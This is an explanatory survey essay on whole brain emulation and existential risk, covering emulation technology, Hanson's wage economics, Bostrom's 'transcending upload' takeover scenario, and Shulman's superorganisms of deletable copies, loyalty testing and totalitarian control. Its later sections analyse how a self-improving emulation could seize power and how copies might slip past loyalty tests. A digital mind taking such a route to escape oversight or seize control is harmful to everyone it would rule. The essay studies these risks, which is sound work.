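# Whole brain emulation and existential risk: how copied or enhanced human minds could be misused at scale

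## What brain emulation is and what is disputed about its danger

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer. Older texts call the result an "upload". A good enough model would have that person's memories, skills and temperament, and would answer a question or a job offer much as the person would. Most of the debate about its dangers starts from the fact that it would also be software. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain, so the debate rests mainly on argument, economic reasoning and engineering estimates.

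Most later writers work from the technical account in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a two-day workshop. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) at each moment, which changes under input I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f once the states of the two systems are matched up, so that the model produces its behaviour by the same internal process as the brain.

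Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast an emulation of a person with a language model trained on that person's diary. The language model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

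Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so any model will drift away from the original over time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that, instead of matching the brain exactly, an emulation need only have errors smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would develop in one of the ways the person might have, but it would not predict what the person will actually do.

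### From a brain to a running model

To begin an emulation, technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living brain would be much harder, so the first person scanned would probably already be dead or would die from the procedure. Software then traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, finished in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the contacts where neurons pass signals). Hundreds of researchers and volunteers helped to check it.

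A map of this kind records which neurons touch and how often, but not how strong the signal is at a given contact or how learning changes it, so modellers have to supply the rest before they can run a simulation. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fly. In their model, every neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses between the two cells, and its type from a machine-learning prediction of the chemical transmitter. They use the same threshold, time constants and membrane resistance for every neuron because nobody can measure these cell by cell.

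The model is crude, but it gets some things right. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. When the modellers switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that controls this movement. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and contradicted others.

A computer runs the model by repeatedly updating the state of every neuron. The model also needs sensory input and a body to control, so its builders connect it to a simulated body in a virtual environment or to a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that simulating the brain and some parts of the body is enough for accurate behaviour.

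Under the plan for whole brain emulation, a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, should be enough. No one would need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. The project looks feasible only for this reason, but it also means that engineers could end up running a mind whose workings they cannot explain.

### How much detail is enough

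The roadmap's most useful contribution is probably its treatment of detail as a choice. It sets out eleven levels, from a set of abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 represents individual neurons and their firing, level 5 adds ion channels, currents and the state of chemical modulation, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Fine-grained models need much more computing power than coarse ones but much less theory about what the brain's modules do.

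Whether brain emulation is feasible depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that there is a scale below which details matter only through a summary of their effects. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce a program's logic without modelling the currents in the chip, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains have no such scale above the atomic one, emulation is very likely out of reach. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6, while two hoped that a coarser level would be enough and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be needed at first. The poll covered only a few interested people and did not settle the question. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems.

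Estimates of the time needed to emulate a human brain run to decades. The Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists had basic models covering nearly all the neurons of a small worm and of the fruit fly. For the mouse, which has 70 million neurons, they had models of only some regions, such as 230,000 neurons of visual cortex. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Eon Systems, a start-up, announced in March 2026 that it had joined a fly brain model to a virtual body, but its mouse emulation is still only planned, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

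### What a mind could do as software

At any moment, an emulation would be a very large file plus a program that updates it. This would make several powers possible, even if the emulated person were not a genius.

Anyone who holds an emulation's file could copy it and run the copy on another machine. The two instances would share a past but diverge as their experiences differed. *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) starts from the low cost of such copying. A surgeon or programmer would have to train only once, and every copy made afterward would have the same skills.

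The operator can also save an emulation's state and restart from it repeatedly. Restarting erases any fatigue, grievance, or change of mind that has developed since, along with any memory of being tested. This lets an employer or a government learn things about an emulation that no one has ever known about another person. Shulman describes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. What the tests revealed about loyalty would apply, at least at first, to every other copy started from the same state.

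An emulation would think faster on faster hardware, within the limits of the machine, and might live through a month of work in a day. Its operator could also edit it, because the properties of each neuron are numbers in a file. Nobody would know in advance what most changes do, but an experimenter with enough copies could try a thousand changes and keep the one that worked. The operator could also delete a copy at any time, which would leave no body, and no gap in the workforce if another copy replaced it.

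A living person with an enhanced brain cannot be copied or restored to an earlier mental state. A drug, an implant or a favourable set of genes might make somebody cleverer, but the result is still one person, who took twenty years to grow up. Surgery and drugs can alter a living brain, but the patient has to live with the results of a failed attempt. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, counts the lack of back-ups and fundamental upgrades among the brain's shortcomings, but this lack also protects against misuse.

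### The feared outcomes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of global harm from which recovery is possible, such as a war that killed a tenth of humanity. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential disaster even if it came to power without bloodshed. Including lost potential in the definition matters here because several of the feared outcomes leave many people, or minds descended from people, alive.

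The literature describes four routes to harm:

- An emulation, or a group of copies acting together, seizes power. Shulman argued that groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could coordinate unusually well, and so might override human values.
- Competition among copies displaces what people care about, without anyone having intended it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already described how unchecked evolution might go on producing complex, intelligent organisation while eliminating what we value.
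- A human ruler uses loyal copies to dominate everyone else. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Whole brain emulation*, lists stable totalitarianism among the worst cases, since digital people would not age or die.
- The copies themselves suffer abuse, perhaps in enormous numbers. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers how such ethical problems should shape policy, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, treat the mistreatment of artificial minds as a danger alongside the threat that such minds might pose to humanity.

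Abuse of copies fits the definition of existential risk less well than the other three, since humanity might prosper while the abuse continued. It belongs in the debate partly because the measures for controlling emulations (testing, resetting, deletion) are hard to distinguish from abuse.

A copied human might be safer than an artificial mind built from scratch, according to 80,000 Hours, because an emulation would probably start with motives like those of its original. But 80,000 Hours adds that those motives might not last in such a strange environment, and that humans can be untrustworthy and cruel to begin with.

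Authors also disagree about where the danger lies. According to the deployment argument, it comes from how many emulations run, how fast they run, what they are connected to and who controls them, rather than from the ability to emulate a brain. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also think much depends on the order of the research and on whether thieves can steal computing time. *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* (Wong, 2024) rejects the alarm altogether. Others doubt that people can hold the technology at a safe stage. In a talk titled *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", although she thought it might help people build safe AI.

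### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

People new to the idea of emulation often ask whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom separate these questions from how it would behave. In their list of success criteria, an emulation achieves social role-fit if it can do the person's job or, in the limiting case, if outsiders who know the person cannot tell its answers from the original's. It succeeds as a mind emulation if it has the same kind of experiences. It succeeds as a personal identity emulation if it continues the original person, so that someone about to be scanned could rationally care about its future as their own. They thought an emulation could meet the criteria up to and including social role-fit without anyone having to make strong metaphysical assumptions.

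Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that a connectome leaves out too much. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances change how neurons work, and drugs that act on them can calm or excite a person, probably without altering the wiring. Two of the leading theories of consciousness he discusses define a conscious state by what it does, such as being available to reasoning and speech, and software could in principle meet that condition. A third, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, holds that consciousness depends on the particular biology of brains. If Block is right, no program would be conscious, however detailed. Mandelbaum claims only that Block's theory is still a serious contender, not that it is correct.

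The point about chemistry is an objection to emulating a brain from a wiring map alone. It is a weaker objection to the roadmap's target, since levels 5 and 6 include chemical modulation, but it makes those levels seem more necessary and the whole project seem harder.

Mandelbaum also argues that consciousness may matter to behaviour. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so emulations that felt nothing might want nothing, and would then be neither useful to employers nor dangerous. This is the best reason to doubt that consciousness can be set aside when assessing the risk, but it proves less than it first seems to. If an emulation reproduces the processes that motivate a person, it will act; if it does not, it has failed to copy the person's behaviour, and the risk arguments never applied to it.

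Those arguments concern what would happen if somebody had software that behaved like a capable human being, and most of them depend only on that behavior. A worker replaced by a copy loses the job whether or not the copy is conscious, and emulated police could arrest people for a dictator without feeling anything. Whether a copy is the same person as the original matters mainly for who would volunteer to be scanned. Only the fear that the copies will be victims requires them to be conscious, because an emulation that feels nothing cannot suffer.

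## Cheap copies, falling wages and the first warnings (1994–2007)

The debate about the dangers of emulation began in late 1993, when Robin Hanson, an artificial intelligence researcher who had just started graduate school in economics, tried to work out what would happen to wages and the labour market if employers could copy workers. He published his answer, *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), in the futurist magazine *Extropy* and later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*.

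He assumed that designing an intelligent program from scratch is extremely hard, so computers might match the brain's processing power long before anyone could write software as capable as a person. Copying a brain would be easier, much as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. Human labour would still be valuable, because nothing else could do the same work, and emulation would be a very cheap way to get more of it.

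### Why wages would fall

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn some minimum income. The copy is already trained and needs no savings, since a lender could buy its hardware and collect the debt from its wages.

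She therefore keeps agreeing to be copied until competition among the copies pushes a contract lawyer's pay down to her minimum. Other lawyers may want more, but they have to compete with her copies. A few willing lawyers are enough to lower pay this far, as long as they don't agree to limit copying. A large fraction of contract lawyers might end up being copies of one woman.

The lowest that pay could go is the subsistence wage, which for an emulation is pay that just covers the rent of the hardware it runs on. Some invented numbers show how far copying might have to go to reach it. Suppose that a human worker earns $50 an hour, that an emulation does the same work on hardware costing $5 an hour, and that the wage w falls with the square root of the workforce:

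w = 50 / √n

Here n is the size of the workforce divided by that of the original human workforce. Making another copy is profitable as long as w is above $5, so copying stops when √n reaches 10. The workforce is then 100 times its original size, with 99 emulations for every human worker.

The square root comes from a standard economic model, of a type Hanson mentions in a footnote, in which output depends on labour and on other capital such as land, buildings and machines. The figures below assume that labour and other capital each receive half of the output and that the amount of other capital stays the same.

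| Emulations per human worker | Hourly wage | Hourly income from other capital, per human worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 |
| 3 | $25 | $100 |
| 24 | $10 | $250 |
| 99 | $5 | $500 |

The final size of the workforce depends heavily on these assumptions. If capital received a third of output instead of half, the wage would fall with the cube root of the workforce's size, and the workforce would have to grow 1,000-fold. The final wage would still be $5, because the price of hardware sets it. New investment could raise wages only until more copies arrived. Cheaper hardware would lower the final wage further.

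Hanson expected several things to slow the fall in wages. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. New workers would need time to learn each job from the people already doing it, and a thousand copies of one mind might be poor at work that needs varied ideas. None of these would protect a trade permanently. Even if nobody in a profession had volunteered for scanning, copies of someone outside it could borrow money to train for the work.

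### Who gains and who loses

In the example, a person who lives on wages alone goes from $50 an hour to $5. A person who also owns an average share of the other capital goes from $100 to $505. A person needs a tenth of that average share to break even. The emulations earn $5 an hour and spend it all on hardware.

Hanson was hopeful because total wealth would rise so much. He advised people to spread their assets before the change, for instance by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a fund. If too few did so, he thought governments should tax emulations rather than ban them, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. With the figures above, a tax of $5 an hour on each emulation would double its cost to $10, and copying would stop at 24 emulations per human worker. The tax would raise $120 an hour for every human worker, so even a person with no capital would have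 $130 an hour. Total output would be half what it would have been without the tax, but still five times the original.

So falling wages alone need not be a disaster for humans if the government can collect the tax. Hanson pointed out that the redistribution would be odd, since it would take from very poor copies and give to comparatively rich humans.

How the copies would fare is harder to judge. Few people today would work for bare subsistence, and if values stayed as they are, copying would stop before wages fell that far, once no capable emulation thought another copy worth making. But Hanson expected copying to change which values were common. The people with the most copies would be capable, willing to work for little and glad to be alive even in hard conditions. Lenders would seek them out because they would be the most likely to repay. Copies would also inherit values much more reliably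 than children do, and a new generation could arrive as fast as factories could build the hardware.

He did not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. In the long run, the lineages that got the best return on their spending, including spending on leisure, would win out. They would keep whatever rest made them more productive and drop the "frills". Attitudes to death would probably change too. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of great success and will otherwise go broke and lose its hardware. People who see that loss as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening will accept the gamble, and will leave more copies than people who see it as death and refuse.

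### An emulation that improves itself

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "shriek", greatly enhanced minds appear but achieve only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", a civilisation of enhanced minds gradually loses the things that people value. His first example of a shriek is a takeover by what he calls a "transcending upload".

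The scenario again assumes that emulation comes before human-level artificial intelligence. Someone makes an emulation more intelligent by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its architecture. Beyond a certain point, the emulation can work out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version is even better at finding improvements. If this happens suddenly, one emulation reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else remains about as intelligent as before. It could quickly invent powerful technologies and prevent anyone else from uploading, and from then on the world might reflect the preferences of a single selfish person.

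Bostrom thought that shrieks as a group had "substantial probability", but he gave no separate figure for this one and did not estimate how fast an emulation could improve itself, which is the main uncertainty. Engineers who do not understand how a brain model works could still run it faster, but they would struggle to streamline it. Hanson's scenario also assumes this ignorance, because he thought the era of emulations would end once people could substantially redesign minds. But an emulation running a hundred times faster than its rivals would have a century of thinking time in a year, which might be enough to learn how to improve itself.

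Hanson had already given a reason not to fear an uprising by emulations. He argued that short people could in theory kill all the tall people, but do not, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because the precedent might make them the next victims. He concluded that emulations should live, work and trade among ordinary people, and that treating them as property would make revolt more likely. The argument is good for large groups with roughly equal abilities, but much weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which one mind is so far ahead that it needs no allies and has no reason to fear becoming the next victim.

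Bostrom thought that early superintelligence could help with other dangers, and he left open the possibility that reaching it through emulation rather than artificial intelligence would be important. He did not conclude that people should avoid emulation.

### Competition that removes what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom started from the same economics as Hanson but described a much darker possibility. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth has been limited because people have fewer children than they could support and children take many years to grow up. Emulations could be copied without that delay, and selection would soon favor those that made as many copies as they could support. Their population might double in days. A state that allowed unlimited copying and promised every copy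 a minimum income would go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would not be enough, because exponential population growth would eventually outpace the growth in territory.

With incomes close to subsistence, anyone who spends resources on something unproductive is at a disadvantage. Bostrom gives two examples of what might disappear.

In the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to separate an emulation into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An emulation might stop doing its own arithmetic because it can buy time on a better arithmetic module, and later do the same with language and with decisions about its own life. Emulations that keep all their abilities lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually, only complexes of modules may remain, some far more intelligent than any human but none of them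 conscious. Their economy would be enormously productive, but nobody would be left to benefit from it.

In the other case, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not remain useful. The most successful workers of the future might do nothing but repetitive labour.

Bostrom gives three replies to the suggestion that jokes or music might survive among emulations as signals of ability, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it. Many displays evolved to attract mates, whereas emulations reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get the same information with less effort. And some wasteful displays, such as gang violence, are not worth preserving.

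Bostrom also doubts that people who value these things could sustain them by paying for them, as hobbyists do now. Stronger competitors might steal their property or get the law changed, and their own values might drift. Everyone might also want such lives to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for them. If property rights held perfectly, the hobbyists might survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He would still count this as a disaster, since most resources would go to purposes that nobody values.

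Both cases rest on assumptions about efficiency, with little evidence for or against them. Bostrom concedes that modules may work best in groups resembling a human mind, in which case outsourcing would not come close to eliminating people. Hanson's analysis also allows for leisure that pays for itself, though nobody knows how much friendship or play would do so. Bostrom argues only that past progress is a poor reason to assume competition will keep producing things we value, not that either case will happen.

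Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that remain conscious and enjoy their lives. A single country could not do this for long, because less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it. He therefore thinks that only a singleton could do it, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level of world order. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforces itself.

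### What each argument depends on

Hanson's prediction about wages depends on copying, as does the speed of the changes that Bostrom described in 2004. If each person could have only one running emulation, the labour supply would grow far more slowly, and selection among values would be much weaker. The takeover described in 2002 would still be possible, since it requires only one emulation. Copies might help that emulation carry out its plans. Later work explores this possibility through superorganisms, which are groups of copies that act together.

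The takeover depends on self-improvement so fast that nobody else can catch up. Wages could fall and drudgery could displace leisure among emulations even if they never became more intelligent than the people they were copied from. The outsourcing case doesn't require runaway improvement either, but it does require engineers who understand the brain well enough to remove a working piece and connect it to another mind.

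A lack of global coordination matters most in the two evolutionary cases, because the remedy fails if some societies refuse to adopt it. It matters for wages for a similar reason, since a country that banned copying would mostly drive it abroad. In the takeover case, coordination need fail only until the leading emulation gets ahead, after which there is a singleton with the wrong person in charge. Bostrom's remedy for the evolutionary danger is therefore very close to the outcome he feared from a takeover, and he acknowledged that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

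### Could regulation keep wages up?

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling the future it described a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a mailing list in March 2006, and the exchange was published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Much of it concerns whether Hanson had recommended low wages or only predicted them. Hanson explained that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse, and Hughes eventually accepted that this had been his aim. In a comment published with the debate, the novelist David Brin agreed with Hanson that one has to understand the unregulated case before prescribing remedies.

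Hughes and Hanson disagreed more about policy. Hughes saw the scenario as an existential risk and wanted governments to slow it down. He proposed limits on copying, a basic income and labour laws for emulations, such as a rule reserving at least 30% of their processing time for their own enrichment. Hanson replied that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of hardware was to prevent the vast majority of emulations from existing.

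Hughes did not see this as a loss, because he thought that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson thought that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so preventing it counts against a policy, though not decisively. Hughes connected this view with the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. Hanson said that he had never found it repugnant. Whether a world full of poor but willing copies would be a catastrophe or an achievement depends largely on this moral disagreement, which better economic forecasts would not settle.

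They also disagreed about redistribution. Hughes wanted to take from the rich and give to the poor, but Hanson asked who would count as poor. Each copy of a much-copied emulation is very poor, but its family of copies may be rich as a whole. A human may have a higher income than any copy but also need far more to stay alive. Hughes admitted that families of copies posed a serious problem and suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and the other representing bodies.

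Hanson was right that "rich to poor" is too vague to serve as a tax code for copies. But Hughes made the stronger argument about unemployed humans, because a government could help them without first deciding how to count copies. Hanson hoped that people could live on their investments, but that offers little to those who have none, and Hughes reminded him that billions of people live on a few dollars a day.

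Hanson had the stronger case on enforcement. Suppose that hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year and the law sets its wage at $100. An emulation who wanted to start a business with 10,000 workers would have to pay $1 million a year to hire them legally. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an emulation efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages more than tenfold, which would still leave them very low by today's standards.

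Hughes answered that employers already break minimum-wage laws and that nobody takes this as a reason to abolish the laws. He also argued that surveillance would become cheaper and that voters could decide how much of it to accept in return for safety. This is a fair answer for a single country with a capable government, but it does not address what Hanson called "free wage zones", places that would attract copying by refusing to regulate it. Hanson said that preventing these zones would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

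## Groups of copies that act as one (2010–2011)

Neither Bostrom nor Hanson and Hughes explained in detail how a worldwide authority over emulations might arise. Carl Shulman, then an independent scholar, thought copying might make such an authority easier to build. In a January seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) compared groups of related programs to colonies of social insects and to the cells of a body. A worker bee may die defending the hive, and cells routinely die for the body's benefit.

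His short paper of the same year applies the idea to emulations. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will accept deletion for the group's aims. Each member could think and talk like an ordinary person, and the members need not be linked into one mind.

### Labour from a saved state

People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. An operator who regularly saves an emulation's state can choose the save from when it worked best and start a copy from it for each short task. When the task is done, the operator deletes that copy and runs a fresh one on the same hardware. For a longer job, the operator lets one copy learn the background, saves its state again and starts further copies from there. Shulman thought this method might multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than about an hour.

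Some invented figures show where the gain comes from. Suppose an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day and averages 60% of its best pace. Its hardware then produces the equivalent of 4.8 hours of peak work a day. If the same hardware instead runs a series of one-hour copies, and each spends ten minutes taking in its instructions and the other 50 working at its best pace, the hardware produces 20 hours of peak work a day. That is about four times as much, but it requires deleting 24 copies a day on every machine.

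Each deleted copy has lived an hour that no other copy will remember. A copy that regards deletion as death would try to escape or refuse to work, so the method works best with emulations that do not mind being deleted.

Working from a saved state raises output once, but experiments in training could keep raising it. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, make the best one the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The operator could test changes to the software in the same way, though most changes would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. If each generation were 2% more productive than the last, productivity would double in 35 generations, but nobody knows how long a human brain could keep improving at that rate.

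Some of what the experimenters learned would work only on the person they had experimented on. Rivals could not use it, so the lineage with the longest record of experiments would keep its lead.

The experimenters would also need to recover their costs. If anyone could run unlimited copies of an improved emulation, wages would fall until nobody made a profit from it. Patents might help, but piracy would be very tempting when labour was most of a business's costs. The copies in a superorganism could agree to limit their numbers. In the earlier wage example, 24 copies per human worker would each earn $10 an hour on hardware that costs $5 an hour, for a total profit of $120 an hour per human worker. At 99 copies per human worker, the profit would be zero. A tax on emulations could raise the same $120, but under this agreement the lineage would keep the money. The example assumes that one lineage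 supplies all the copies, since a rival could otherwise add more.

### Testing copies for loyalty

Tests on copies of a saved state can show how loyal a fresh copy is likely to be, but copies change as they gain experience. A copy that spends a year guarding dissidents may come to sympathise with them. Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had drifted far, and replaced by fresh copies of the tested state. This way, any number of workers could share the same stable aims and cooperate without a court to enforce their promises.

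Such tests would be far more informative than a job interview, but they would not provide certainty. Suppose 10,000 copies each get a staged chance to betray the group and none takes it. By a standard statistical rule, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate of betrayal in similar situations is below 3 in 10,000. Among a billion working copies, each facing one such temptation, that would still allow up to 300,000 betrayals. The copies' similarity is also a weakness, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade many others. A reset erases a copy's memory of a test, but not what the person knew before the scan, which might include the fact that operators test copies.

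### Would people accept deletion?

Shulman describes several attitudes that could lead an emulation to accept deletion. One comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory, intention and character, not identity itself. On this view, losing one copy may matter little if another with nearly all the same memories carries on.

Someone who thinks of each copy as a separate person might still accept deletion for a cause. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He expects the best candidates for emulation to combine suitable values and views about identity with skill at their work.

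Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to make its copies unselfish towards each other. Before it is copied, it has equal reason to care about both copies, since both will continue its life. Suppose one copy could later give up $1 to save the other $10. The original would want it to do so, but a selfish copy would refuse. The original therefore has a motive to train both copies in advance to care about each other.

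Shulman cited a 2009 survey to show that suitable views about identity are not rare. Respondents considered a "teletransporter", a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports that among 931 faculty members, mostly from leading English-speaking departments, 36.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, 31.1% accepted or leaned towards death and 32.7% gave some other answer. Among all 3,226 respondents, including many from outside the faculty group, only 13.1% firmly accepted survival and 14.1% firmly accepted death (Econlib, 2009).

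The organisers surveyed philosophers again in 2020 and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered it, 27.5% thought that the person would survive and 54.2% thought that the person would die. In the same survey, 35.2% thought that a person would survive the teletransporter and 40.1% thought not. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many philosophers object to the digital brain as well as to the copying. An emulation would have less reason to worry about becoming digital because it already would be, so moving to another computer would be more like using the teletransporter.

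These surveys are only a rough test of Shulman's premise. In both questions one person goes in and at most one comes out, whereas his premise requires people to accept deletion because a sibling copy survives. Shulman acknowledged this difference. If two copies start from a state saved at nine o'clock and the operator deletes one at ten, the other has no memory of the deleted copy's hour, so a philosopher who would use the teletransporter might still object. A follower of Parfit might call the teletransporter "death" but not be troubled by it.

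People who volunteer for scanning may also think differently from philosophers. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, a survey about preserving people at very low temperatures for possible revival, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about the public, but early volunteers for emulation might well come from such a group.

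The 2020 result weakens the suggestion that ordinary people would readily become members of a superorganism. It weakens the evolutionary argument much less, because that argument depends on only a few suitable people. One capable person with unusual attitudes could have a billion copies, as with Hanson's contract lawyer.

### Why such groups might spread

Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, a small advantage in productivity can determine which emulations exist. For example, an ordinary emulation might earn $5 an hour on a machine that rents for $5 an hour, while a superorganism gets $8 worth of work an hour from the same machine. The superorganism could pay $6 in rent and still make a profit, but the ordinary emulation could not match that without savings or other income. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily come to make up most of the emulation population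 in an unregulated market.

A government could ban the practices that give superorganisms their advantage, but enforcing the ban might require emulated police, who might themselves work best as a superorganism. The government would also have to worry about falling behind other countries. Shulman, following Hanson, thought an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If one economy doubles every four weeks and an equally large rival doubles every five, the faster one will be about six times as large after a year. The slower country might then drop its ban, or the faster one might use its lead to spread its values or disarm everyone else.

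This part of the argument depends heavily on the growth rates. If one economy doubled every 16 years and the other every 20, it would take more than 200 years for the same gap to develop, which would leave much more time to negotiate.

### A war that only one side fears

Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will then kill 90% of the attacker's population.

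Each of the attacker's citizens faces a 90% chance of death, and if they care mainly about their own lives, almost nothing they could gain would be worth that risk. A superorganism that could build new hardware would see the same loss as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. Growing back from a tenth of its population would take about 3.3 doublings, so if it doubled every four weeks, it would return to its original size in about 13 weeks, with no rival.

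Threatening a superorganism with more destructive retaliation would do little more to deter it, because losses that would terrify a human population would mostly just delay it. If retaliation destroyed 99.9% of the attackers instead of 90%, the survivors would need about ten doublings to recover, which would take 40 weeks instead of 13.

The example leaves out much of what makes war destructive. The strikes would destroy factories and power stations as well as computers, so the first doublings afterwards would probably be much slower than those before the war. The attacker would also need enough saved states, factories and records in places the enemy could not reach. Even a superorganism would have reason to fear retaliation that could destroy all of these. It would also have to care little about any humans living under its rule, since they would die permanently.

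Even so, Shulman's conclusion about deterrence seems right in general. Nuclear deterrence assumes that leaders value something their enemies can destroy. A government that places little value on its members' lives has less to lose, and copying would make it easy to maintain that attitude across an entire population.

### Tyranny and treaties

Shulman thought that superorganisms would increase the risk of an emulation with objectionable values taking permanent control, but reduce the risk of destructive competition by making it easier to create an authority that could end it. Bostrom had described both as existential risks.

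The danger is that a ruler could staff the army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one saved state, perhaps one copy for every other resident. Human dictators have to worry about ambitious generals and soldiers who refuse to fire on crowds. A ruler would have much less to fear from either if all officials started from a tested state and served only briefly before a fresh copy replaced them. Shulman called the possible result "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Later writers on lock-in discuss who would command such copies.

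The same officials could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons. They might also solve an old problem in arms control. States are reluctant to admit foreign inspectors, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also learn where to attack. Shulman suggests a way around this for two hostile states that are each governed by copies from a different lineage:

- Each side contributes copies to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all of them can examine the incoming sensor data.
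- Every member has an independent way to raise the alarm if it detects a violation. Messages to the outside are public and very short, so that nobody can hide military secrets in them.
- The operators regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, which erases what they have learned about the country they inspected.

An inspector who can report a violation but cannot remember the location of a missile base would be extremely useful. However, the scheme requires each side to trust the computers that run the inspectors. Publishing the program helps, but a state could still tamper with a chip or feed the inspectors false images. Shulman does not explain how to rule this out.

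If many lineages joined, the inspection system could grow into a singleton. The members would have strong reasons to want one, because without it competition would push each lineage to try any change that made it more productive, even at some risk of insanity or altered values. Lineages that fell behind could not pay for their hardware. Later, colonists in space might use nearly all the resources they found to expand faster than their rivals, leaving little for worthwhile lives.

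Emulations might therefore try to create a singleton, but competition could already have changed their values by the time they succeeded. Shulman advised selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that any authority they later formed would be closer to human values. This makes the choice of whom to scan first extremely important, but leaves open who would make that choice.

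### Hanson's reply

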